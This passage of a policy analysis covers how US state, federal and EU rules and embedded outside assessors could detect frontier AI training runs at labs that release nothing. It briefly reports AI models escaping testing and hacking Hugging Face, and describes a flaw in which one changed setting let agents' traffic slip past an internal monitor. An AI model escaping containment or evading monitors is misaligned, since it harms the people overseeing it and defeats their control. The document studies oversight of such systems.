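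Bullock has the better case on the words of the statute, though no court ruled on it. He expected no lawsuit, because probably only a lab subject to the rule could sue, and none of the labs that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The political objection was harder to answer. The more broadly "national defense" is read, the more the Act becomes a general power to regulate industry without a new vote in Congress. This criticism continued after the order ended. Writing in October, Grabow (2026) complained in *The Defense Production Act* of the Act's "ever-expanding definition of national defense", in connection with industrial subsidies.

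Companies objected more to the workload. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and concluded that the estimate was too low, because each report would require work from computing, testing, business and legal teams. It asked for annual reports. CCIA wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two a year and more time to respond. Bullock described the duty as little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months.

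Even if BIS underestimated the work by a factor of ten, it would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company, which anyone who can rent tens of thousands of chips can afford. The reporting schedule deserves more thought than the hours. Two reports a year, each covering the next six months, would still cover the whole year, so the main drawback of Anthropic's request was that the government would have learned of changed plans later. Annual reports would have to cover a full year of plans, or a lab could start and finish a 90-day run without telling anyone in advance.

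Nearly everyone who would have had to report was concerned about confidentiality. The reports would describe unreleased models and the security around them, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. CCIA considered ordinary email too insecure and, like the Chamber, wanted the reports to be explicitly exempt from public records requests. OpenAI, again according to Bullock, asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. BIS had already promised to treat everything as confidential under the Act, but that would not prevent emailed reports from being stolen, so the companies were right to ask for a safer way to file.

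Secrecy, however, makes the reports harder to verify. If only BIS can read them, no outside researcher, employee or rival can point out a false one. A regulator with many inspectors can do without that help, but BIS had not proposed any inspectors, so it had more reason than most regulators to publish something, such as the number of runs reported and their approximate size.

Critics including Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of computing thresholds to trigger reporting. Supporters of reporting also saw a problem with them, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. BIS expected to update its thresholds as technology advanced. For a lab that does not release its models, computing power has no obvious replacement as a trigger, because a duty that depends on a model's abilities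 cannot begin until someone has trained and tested the model.

### Revocation and what remains

In October 2024, Bullock predicted that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. On the new administration's first day, President Trump used Order 14148 to revoke Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and three days later he signed another order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to require reports from developers and cluster owners. It also ended the temporary thresholds and the instruction to propose reporting by cloud providers.

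The proposed rule had not become law by then and so bound no one, which means the January 2024 survey appears to be the only report that the government compelled companies to make under section 4.2. Whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal is unclear. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not final, though it collected its copy of the text in November 2024, before the revocation (AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024)). A formal withdrawal would make little practical difference, since the proposal depended on the revoked order.

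The revocation did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which is a statute. While that section is in force, a president could order a similar survey again, this time with inspections. But most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the reporting power is not among the permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The expiring powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress restored them that November until January 30, 2026, and then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Any new scheme based on section 705 would need further extensions to continue after that date.

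## Reporting duties triggered by training, by release or by revenue

Since the revocation, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU has introduced a notification duty. None of these rules would require the hypothetical lab to tell a government that it is carrying out a large training run. The state laws define a developer by the computation it uses, but most of their duties apply when a developer releases a model or earns more than $500 million a year. The EU's duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market.

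The lab's result also depends on its utilization, which can put its run above the states' threshold, at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, or below it, at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### California's duties for every frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The proposed federal rule left open whether to count them.

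A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computation. The hypothetical lab can therefore come under SB 53 on the first day of its run, before any release. If it plans a smaller run and crosses the threshold by accident, it becomes a frontier developer at that point. It does not have to tell anyone in either case, because SB 53 has no register of frontier developers and does not require them to report the size, date or place of a run.

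A frontier developer with little or no revenue has four main duties:

- to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model;
- to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- to make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its frontier models;
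- to let employees who work on such risks report them without retaliation.

The first duty depends on release. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing it mainly for help developing or evaluating it does not count. SSI could probably show an unreleased model to Nvidia's engineers for joint development without publishing anything. Letting Nvidia use the model in its own business would be deployment. Even then, a small developer's report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and does not have to include the amount of computation.

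The incident duty in SB 53 does apply to unreleased models, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers thefts of model weights and losses of control that kill or injure someone, and harm caused by a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

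In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called that a mistake. If a break-in at another company falls outside the definition, a lab with no users could have a serious accident and lawfully not report it.

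Enforcement is weaker still for small developers. SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller lab that hides an incident faces no fine under SB 53. California's general law on unfair business practices might let the Attorney General act against that lab, and employees can sue over retaliation.

### The $500 million revenue test

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so the $7 billion SSI has raised does not count. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a lab with no earlier revenue that earned $10 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

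The California Legislature added the test late in the bill's passage. A July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes a $100 million threshold, intended "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later Assembly analysis lists an increase to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Those changes also removed independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer.

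Concern for startups makes sense for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, but a lab that can train above 10^26 FLOP can afford to write a few reports. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 86 million chip-hours that the hypothetical lab uses in one quarter cost about $173 million.

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which it defines as persons "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly. A rich company therefore cannot avoid the revenue test by training its models in a subsidiary. A minority shareholder's revenue does not count unless the shareholder controls the lab, so neither Nvidia's stake in SSI nor any stake Alphabet may hold would make SSI a large developer.

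SB 53 does not define control, but federal securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or otherwise. Under that definition, an investor with a small stake and a veto over the lab's main decisions might count as an affiliate. Advance notice of decisions or an observer's seat on the board, which FTC staff found in some cloud partnerships, probably would not be enough. Nothing public suggests that an investor controls SSI, but the terms of the investments are private, so an outsider cannot rule it out.

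### Reports on internal use

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, a duty that seems meant for unreleased models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company.

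The revenue test exempts a lab that sells nothing, even though all of its work is internal. If the lab had to report, the state would learn about its model's use and dangers, but perhaps nothing about the training run that produced it. A developer could also report nothing while a model was still in training, because nobody would be using it yet.

New York and Illinois kept this arrangement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same thresholds and definition of an affiliate as California's law. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. Large developers must also send the internal-use summaries, on a schedule that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must accept. Penalties again apply to large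 developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The RAISE Act also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The office will publish the list of developers that have filed. The ownership disclosures would help an examiner find conflicted providers, because a cloud company that owned 5 percent of a privately held lab would have to be named. An examiner would want to know who owns SSI, but without revenue SSI does not have to file.

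The Act also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Training in a New York data center would probably be enough, and employees using the model from a New York office might be too. A lab that kept its staff and machines elsewhere and released nothing would have no link to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes all three state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. That covers most companies, but a lab that releases nothing has no such users. SSI has an office in Palo Alto, so California has the clearest claim to jurisdiction over it.

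New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements where these would serve safety and transparency. This arguably covers a rule requiring every frontier developer to report the start of a training run. However, the Act's examples, such as information after an incident, are more modest, and the Act sets no penalty for a small developer that ignores such a rule.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follows the other two laws. It would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also file internal-use summaries, name their 5 percent owners and, from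 2028, pay for yearly independent audits.

The engrossed bill's definition of a frontier developer covers someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, but omits California's phrase about the computation a developer intends to use. A lab halfway through a run could argue that it has not yet used 10^26 operations and so has no frontier model. A court might well reject that reading because it would leave "initiates the training of" with very little meaning, but California's wording avoids the argument.

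### What the EU means by placing a model on the market

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Both versions of the hypothetical lab far exceed this threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as their abilities and number of users.

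Under Article 52, the two weeks begin when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. A company can usually tell from the number of chips and hours it plans to use that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should therefore learn of the run before or during training. For such companies, the EU comes closer than any of the states to requiring advance notice of training.

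But the duty falls on a provider, which the Act defines as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Publishing the weights or opening a chatbot to European users would normally qualify, but finishing a training run would not. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

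Using a model only internally can still trigger the Act's duties. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The hypothetical lab would probably be exempt if it kept its model private and only studied it, but might not be if it used even a private model to do paid research for a German drug company.

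A lab that releases nothing thus does not have to notify the Commission, however large its training run. The duty to notify depends more on the lab's intentions than on how much computation it uses, and intentions are hard to check. A lab could train a model as research, decide a year later to sell it in Europe, and notify the Commission only then. The Commission would need internal documents to show that the lab had planned a release all along.

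### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The current federal scheme has no computing threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order is mainly about cyberattacks. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and it made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models perform well enough to be "covered frontier models".

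Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance for developing or releasing models.

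The 30-day period precedes a release, including one limited to selected partners, so it never begins for a lab that doesn't release its model. SSI could volunteer a model still in development, but no rule requires a developer to do so. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme could have gaps if major developers stayed out or if the criteria for covered models were too narrow. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government can evidently compel a company in an individual case, but only if it knows the model exists.

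The framework may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. When Conner wrote on October 13, the administration had not released the framework publicly, and it was unclear which models it covered, who had access to the document, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A classified process sets the threshold on the hacking test, so a lab's investors, employees and rivals may be unable to tell whether its model qualifies. The pressure to comply also has the least effect on a lab that has no release to delay.

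The measures published in autumn 2026 did not create a federal duty to report training. California's governor had recently signed two laws about who may check AI systems: SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, on a state registry of AI auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These laws affect the supply of checkers, which is useful only once labs are required to let them in.

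### Proposals that would reach further into development

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 26, 2026). The plan would give the federal government a closer view of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

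For labs that don't release models, disclosing how they use AI systems for research is a more suitable requirement than disclosing release dates or languages. A lab with no customers can devote its best model entirely to designing the next one without any outsider seeing it. Disclosure would still depend on the lab's own account. To check that account, an examiner would need to know how many chip-hours went to AI systems doing research, which is the kind of entry a compute ledger contains.

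Congress has also considered requirements. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluation before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is a clearer example of a training trigger. It would apply above 10^26 operations, and its definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program. Bills will expire if this Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

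California may act first. On November 18 the Governor of California announced recommendations for state standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing and verification both during training and at deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If lawmakers adopted them, the effect on a lab like SSI would depend on whether the law kept a revenue test.

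The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on December 7, would make leading developers publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Independent evaluators would verify the reports. No current law requires anything so close to a compute ledger. But Josh Becker, the state senator who introduced the bill, said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. Labs that have released no model are hard to rank by speed, so such a rule would need a measure that doesn't depend on releases, such as the number of chips.

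### How well 10^26 FLOP identifies important models

All three state laws depend on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which appears to exclude many of the models it was meant to cover. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so if he is right, many of the year's most capable models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. His statement is somewhat more credible because it suggests that his own company should have more legal duties, although a lower threshold would burden its competitors too.

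The claim is plausible because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and is trained on 50 trillion tokens needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient algorithms add to the problem. It also pointed out that the threshold missed DeepSeek's latest models, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

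Crowell & Moring, however, cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The largest training runs can keep growing while smaller ones become good enough to matter. A fixed threshold would then cover more models each year and still miss some important ones.

The state laws also count each model separately. In a year at 34 percent utilization, the hypothetical lab's cluster would perform about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train four models of 10^26 each. If the lab kept each model slightly under the limit, it would never become a frontier developer. It might have good research reasons for training several medium-sized models, so the pattern alone would not prove evasion.

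Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover both versions of the lab, but also many more companies. About 3,800 H100s could reach that level in 90 days, at a cost of roughly $17 million under the same price assumption. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, from 12 developers, according to Rijo. That would be a manageable number of notifications, but requiring yearly audits from every company that spends $17 million on a run is harder to justify. This is a reason to use a low threshold for notice of a run and a higher one for expensive duties.

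A compute trigger can work before training begins, because the lab can calculate how much compute it plans to use. Compute is an imperfect sign of danger, but that doesn't matter much for a duty to announce a run. A bigger problem is that when a run is close to the threshold, whether it must be reported depends on the lab's own figure for hardware utilization.

Spending is easier to audit because it leaves invoices and bank records. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or with a compute cost above $100 million. Its purpose differs from that of SB 315, since it would limit developers' liability if they published a safety protocol, but its definition could support a reporting duty. The hypothetical lab's $173 million would exceed the cost threshold at either utilization rate. The main difficulty with a cost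 threshold is that the price of the same computation varies. Investors give discounts, a lab that owns its chips pays no rent, and cheaper hardware lets $100 million buy more computation every year. Counting chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, would avoid most of these problems and still not depend on utilization.

Capability triggers, like the federal hacking test, come closest to what regulators worry about, and they can catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train. They are a weak way to discover unreleased models, because only the developer can test a model it hasn't released. They would work better as a second step, once the regulator knows where to look from a notice based on chips or computation.

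California is due to review the definitions in SB 53 by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the review must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders can check the revenue test fairly well for public companies, which publish their accounts, and SSI's revenue is known to be zero. They can verify very little about computation, because SB 53 gives them no chip counts, hours or bills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Requiring notice from every frontier developer, with no revenue exemption, would be a small change to SB 53 and would fill its largest gap for labs like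 SSI.

The table shows how the rules apply to the hypothetical lab, which has released nothing and has no revenue. The state entries assume that the lab has a sufficient connection to the state.

| Law | What triggers its duties | Lab at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | Lab at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26; further duties on release or above $500 million in revenue | Reports critical safety incidents within 15 days; no report of the run | No duties |
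| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours; no report of the run | No duties |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 (engrossed text) | Same thresholds | Reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours; no report of the run | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 by a provider that places the model on the EU market | No notification while the model stays in research | Same |
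| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified hacking test, if the developer volunteers | No duties; may ask for an assessment | Same |

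## Government inspectors and outside assessors inside the lab

Someone who can enter the lab, read its logs and question its engineers can check figures that a regulator would otherwise have to take on trust, such as the utilization rate that determines whether the hypothetical lab is above or below 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors are officials who enter by legal right, while assessors work for private outside bodies and enter under a contract with the lab. The two may do much the same work. The difference matters most when the lab has something to hide, because it can turn an assessor away or let the contract expire, but it breaks the law if it refuses an inspector.

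Inspectors have long worked in banking and nuclear power. In 2026, the outsiders who gained access to frontier AI companies were mostly assessors, and Anthropic and OpenAI set the terms of that access.

### Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. By statute, examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They choose which loan files to read and can come back the next day with more questions. Their findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish its examination report. Confidentiality makes bankers more willing to hand over embarrassing documents, but outsiders may not learn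 that examiners had seen a problem until after the bank has failed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Each plant has at least two. The plant must give them free office space and the same immediate access as its own employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Unlike bank regulators, the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, leaving out security details.

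Both systems do well on the four tests of independence. The companies pay for much of their own supervision, but they cannot withhold the fees if they dislike an inspector. The agency appoints and dismisses the inspectors, who decide what to look at, and the agency decides what to publish. Banks have one way around this, which is to switch to a type of license that a different agency supervises. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, moving to an agency that had a reputation for leniency and that Congress later abolished. An AI lab could try something similar by moving its staff and machines to another state.

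International inspectors have weaker rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may inspect only agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The inspected state must consent to each inspector and can send its own officials with them. Even these rights took time to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded. A country can authorize inspections of labs on its own territory by passing a law.

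At the hypothetical lab, a resident inspector could arrive on any day she chose, see which jobs were running on the 40,000 chips, and ask the engineers in charge to explain them. Her findings would be strong evidence that a training run exists and that the chips are training a model. Establishing the size of the run would take longer because it requires an audit of the compute ledger.

An inspector could also help check that the lab has disclosed all the computing power it uses. If the lab rented machines from a second provider, its accounts should show the payments, and an executive who denied the rental under oath would risk prosecution. The accounts would not show computing power that an investor supplied for free, so the inspector would also need to read the investment agreements. Bank examiners already have access this broad. An inspector with authority only inside the data center would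 miss most of this evidence.

### What governments can demand today

No Western government is known to keep resident inspectors at an AI lab. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK science department's AI Security Institute both test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Neither began with a legal right to enter a lab, demand its records or question its staff. They have worked through voluntary agreements with developers, mostly to test models around the time of release, so a lab with nothing to release can decline to sign one. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer published an issue titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

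Other authorities can compel answers on particular subjects. The FTC did so for its study of cloud partnerships, congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and police can search a lab if a judge finds probable cause of a crime. These powers cannot replace a person who is in the lab every day, because someone must first suspect a problem or choose a subject, and the company's own lawyers collect the documents for an order or a subpoena.

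The European Commission has had stronger powers under the AI Act since August 2026. It can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, including through its source code, and fine the provider. But a lab that keeps its model off the European market is not a provider under the Act.

Ziosi explains that California's SB 53 allows government bodies to verify companies' claims about risks. Officials would have little to verify at a developer without revenue, because SB 53 requires it to make so few claims. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced on July 23, 2026, whose full title mentions independent evaluation.

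### Objections to government inspectors

Governments may struggle to find inspectors who understand the work, because a frontier lab can pay an engineer many times a civil servant's salary. The science is also unsettled. Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no established methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" companies' safety may be premature. This is a serious objection to having inspectors certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker objection to having them check how many chips a lab used and for how long. That work is closer to accounting and needs only a few people who can read a cluster's logs.

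Labs worry more about leaks, because an inspector would see information that rivals and foreign spies want. Attackers already target organizations that hold such secrets. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses.

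Other industries have found ways to manage this risk. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on its own computers, which record every session. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having an AI system screen a lab's code and show inspectors only the findings that bear on compliance, although someone would have to verify the screening system. To check claims about the size of a run, inspectors need job names, chip counts and hours, and would not have to examine the lab's algorithms unless those records failed to match.

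Political pressure is harder to prevent. A government could use inspections to punish a lab that had displeased it, or ignore violations by a favored one. The usual protection is an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member in June 2025 before his term had ended. A statute that allowed inspectors to examine only computing use, and required them to visit every lab with more than a certain number of chips, would limit the damage by giving officials less room to pick targets. Sending each report to both a federal and a state agency would make it harder to suppress.

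Inspectors can also come to identify with the company they see every day, or hope to work for it. This problem, called capture, is more likely in AI because so few people have the right expertise. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53 lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another contributor who now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

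The NRC rotates its inspectors between plants, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they examined. These rules help keep inspectors independent, but access and independence are not enough if the agency hesitates to act. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank correct them.

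These objections are reasons to give inspectors a narrow task. Checking the size and number of training runs requires fewer experts, exposes fewer secrets and leaves less to an official's judgment than deciding whether a model is safe.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Assessors of frontier AI started out testing nearly finished models, which companies gave them shortly before release, usually over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants assessors to have the same access as employees. This arrangement would suit a lab that never releases anything, because assessors would not have to wait for a release date.

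METR was the first to try this, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the tester found that changing a single setting made the agents' traffic look like something else, so the monitor ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The pilot was part of a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

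That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised assessors continuous access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six team members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. They assess risk, and METR publishes the results. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

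Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. In its earlier work, METR accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies but no fees.

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to a few categories, such as security-sensitive and commercially sensitive information. But for this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence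 it could and could not discuss.

This matters for training runs because Anthropic names compute and training information among the things it cannot share publicly. METR's team might well see how many chips a run used, but readers would get only METR's opinion of the figure. That may be enough for a regulator who trusts METR, though it would be better to send the unredacted version to a government body. Charnock and colleagues recommend doing so only for serious or unresolved concerns.

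METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the argument (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, including the results of METR's own tests.

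In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, which is what separates an inspector from an assessor. The charge about ties is harder to settle, because METR's May review included unwelcome findings despite them.

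### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside assessors employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with four organizations, each with its own task. Besides METR and Apollo, they are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models.

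| Assessor | What it examines | Access to unreleased models or runs | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected unreleased models, training checkpoints and training data | OpenAI may request redactions; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
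| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples of checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | At least one internal-only model | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

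Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI had to approve each member of the team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI turns down. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

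Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, but it can remove the evidence behind the finding. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that information is missing but not what it is.

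OpenAI's principles also let it ask assessors to delay publication so that it has time to fix problems first, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable when assessors report a security hole that an attacker could use. It is less justified when they report that a training run was larger than the company declared, since the company cannot fix that.

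None of this matches the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than the promise. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Critics said this might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily.

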